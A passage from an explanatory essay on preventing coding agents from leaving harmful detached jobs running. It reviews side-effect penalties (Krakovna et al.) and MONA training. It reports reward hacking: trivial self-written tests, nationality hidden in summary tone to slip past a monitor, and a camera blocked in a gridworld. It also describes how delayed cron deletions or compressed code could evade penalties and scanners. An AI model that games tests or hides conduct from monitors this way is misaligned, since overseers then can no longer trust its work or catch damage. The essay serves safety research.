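Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and consider it manageable because people can discover a faulty answer and ask again with a better understanding of the problem. That seems reasonable for a research proposal, but it is less reassuring for an archiving script that might delete records for months before anyone notices. Cohen and colleagues also argue that an operator could defeat a threat from the agent by doing nothing in the outside world. Refusing to install the script would work equally well, but the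 agent would be of little use to an operator who never acted on its answers.

A coding agent with a shell on a live server is not enclosed in such a room. Its tool calls reach the outside world before its reward is final, so changing the outside world can raise the reward. The closest practical equivalent is probably a container with no network connection, which a proposed code change can leave only after the episode has ended and a person has reviewed it. This resembles the way Holloran reviews pull requests, and it lets the reviewer rather than the agent decide whether to launch anything.

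### Paying in advance for delayed effects

Another approach lets the agent affect the outside world but makes it pay for the damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every tick:

*r* − β × *d*.

Here *r* is the reward for the task and β sets the weight of the penalty. *d* compares *s*, the state of the world after the agent's latest action, with *s*′, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on that tick.

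Relative reachability measures how much an action reduces the agent's ability to reach other states, averaged across all possible states. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases rules out many more states, so the penalty is larger.

Comparing only the present states can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two ticks later. Right after the action, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, the agent's latest action is a different one, and the vase would have broken without it too, so the comparison never penalizes the agent for the vase.

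Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts. The software predicts what would happen after *s* if the agent did nothing from then on, and makes the same prediction for *s*′. For any state *x*, let *V*ₓ(*s*) be how easily the agent could reach *x* from *s*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the predicted states after *s*, the rollout value is

*RV*ₓ(*s*) = (1 − γ) × [*V*ₓ(*s*) + γ*V*ₓ(*s*₁) + γ²*V*ₓ(*s*₂) + …],

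and the penalty is

*d* = the average, over all states *x*, of max(*RV*ₓ(*s*′) − *RV*ₓ(*s*), 0).

For the vase, the two predictions differ as soon as the agent puts it on the belt, so the agent pays then.

The same calculation works for a cron job. Suppose that at noon an agent creates a job that will delete a backup at noon the next day, and that a share *p* of all possible states requires the backup. The two predicted futures offer the same possibilities for 288 five-minute ticks, after which one of them no longer has the backup. The penalty at launch is

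*p* × (1 − γ) × (γ²⁸⁸ + γ²⁸⁹ + …) = *p* × γ²⁸⁸,

or about 0.055*p* when γ is 0.99. The agent pays even if its episode ends a minute after it creates the job. Assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards is also realistic for detached work, since the agent won't be there to intervene.

### Endless jobs and wrong predictions

However, discounting reduces the penalty for delayed damage. Deleting the backup immediately would incur the full penalty *p*, about 18 times as much as scheduling the deletion for tomorrow. Scheduling it for next week would incur only about 0.0000000016*p*. An agent trying to free disk space could avoid nearly all of the penalty by scheduling the deletion for later.

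A job with no end date shows the same weakness. Suppose the cron job deletes another equally important backup every day, and there are plenty of backups. The penalty becomes

*p* × (γ²⁸⁸ + γ⁵⁷⁶ + γ⁸⁶⁴ + …) ≈ 0.059*p*,

which is only 6% more than the penalty for one deletion. Raising γ helps a great deal. At 0.9999 per tick, one deletion costs about 0.97*p*, and the endless job about 34*p*. A designer could presumably give the rollouts a higher discount factor than the task reward, so that an agent could ignore distant rewards while still paying for distant damage.

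The penalty also gives no reward for cleaning up. If the agent removes the cron job at 1 pm, it incurs no further penalty, but the noon penalty still stands. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that penalises gains in reachability as well as losses. That version would penalise the agent again for removing the job.

These proposals assume an accurate prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment in their experiments. If a model left out the scheduler, or assumed that nothing happens after the episode ends, it would predict the same future with and without the cron job, and the penalty would be zero. A model could also wrongly predict damage from a harmless job, which would discourage useful work.

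Training could make such errors worse, because actions earn too much reward when the world model underestimates their damage, and the agent learns to prefer them. Scheduled prompts would be especially difficult, because the world model would have to predict a language model's decisions on every run, perhaps for months.

The experimental results all come from gridworlds. In the one closest to detached work, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Some simpler penalties compared the world with one in which the agent had done nothing since the start and the vase had broken. Under those penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. With the stepwise comparison and rollouts, it left the vase off the belt.

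Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation isn't feasible in much larger environments, because it compares all pairs of states. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for the penalty. If a self-driving car would crash whenever its agent did nothing, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside it.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that relies on an overseer's judgement instead of a model of the world. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training considers only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

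immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval of a step on how useful they expect it to be later. An agent can therefore learn to take a step whose benefit comes ten steps later, but only if the overseer can see why it is a good idea.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that would not have worked separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when choosing a step. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of that step, for example by making a bad idea look good.

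They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model:

| Task | Agent | Ordinary training | MONA |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Language model, two steps | Wrote trivial tests and programs that only had to pass them | Wrote better tests and more correct programs |
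| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Language model, two steps | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Gridworld, up to 50 steps | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the programming task, the reward for the program depended on the agent's own tests. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times with a list already in order, so its program passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

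For the loans, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With one point for a correct decision and minus one for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

MONA reached roughly this score, and ordinary training exceeded it. Under ordinary training, the agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with identical finances, but the monitor that checked the summaries for nationality almost never flagged them.

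*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using data the DeepMind team released, that the gridworld agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. MONA produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

These are good results for a training method, and the two language-model tasks make them more relevant to today's agents than the vase experiments are. But two steps is a very short episode, and all the cheating happened within an episode, so none of the tasks shows what a MONA agent would leave running afterwards.

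### When the overseer looks at outcomes

Under MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on observing what an action led to. Trainers therefore cannot judge a launch by listing the processes on the machine a day later and lowering the agent's score if any are still running.

Farquhar and colleagues tested why this matters in the loan task by having a second, fixed model make the decision from the agent's summary and using the resulting score as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to use nationality, so the cheating returned even though training optimized over only one step.

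Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent whose trainers scan its outgoing messages for malicious code, and that learns to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under ordinary training, an agent that lost points for leftover processes might similarly learn to schedule a job instead, which wouldn't appear in the process list between runs. Under MONA, it would have no reason to learn this unless the overseer thought scheduling was the better choice.

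Heath replaced the gridworld's perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer could build. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has barely learned to push a box has few chances to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe with a competent agent.

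### Whether an overseer would recognise a risky launch

MONA doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small to have an unacceptably dangerous effect by itself. In a version of the gridworld where blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could be trained with a longer horizon before it began to cheat. Launching a script takes one step, so no horizon is short enough to rule it out, and whether training discourages it depends on the overseer's approval.

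If the agent writes a file called `sync.sh` on step 3 and runs `./sync.sh &` on step 9, an overseer who reads only the step 9 command learns that something will run in the background, but not what it does or when it stops. An overseer who also reads the file can easily spot an endless loop or a cron entry with no end date. Under MONA, the overseer has time to read it because approval is needed only during training, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that judging a step could even involve an entire research project.

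Other launches are harder to judge. To judge a pushed commit, the overseer would also need to check the repository's workflow files. The overseer couldn't tell from any file what a scheduled prompt will lead to, but could still check whether the job has an end date, a spending limit and narrow permissions.

An overseer who can't foresee the consequences might reject every launch, which would make the agent much less useful for programming. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may reduce performance, because agents won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2025 they advised developers not to use it yet, both for that reason and because they thought the risks from current systems were limited.

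The trained agent also has to apply what it learned without an overseer judging its steps. If the overseer approved many background launches for builds and test servers, which usually have a clear end, the agent might launch monitoring jobs the same way, even though they often have no clear end. Ash's two endless scripts did what the user had asked, so an overseer who considered only whether they would monitor the file could well have approved them. An overseer told to reject any launch without a stopping time would have rejected both.
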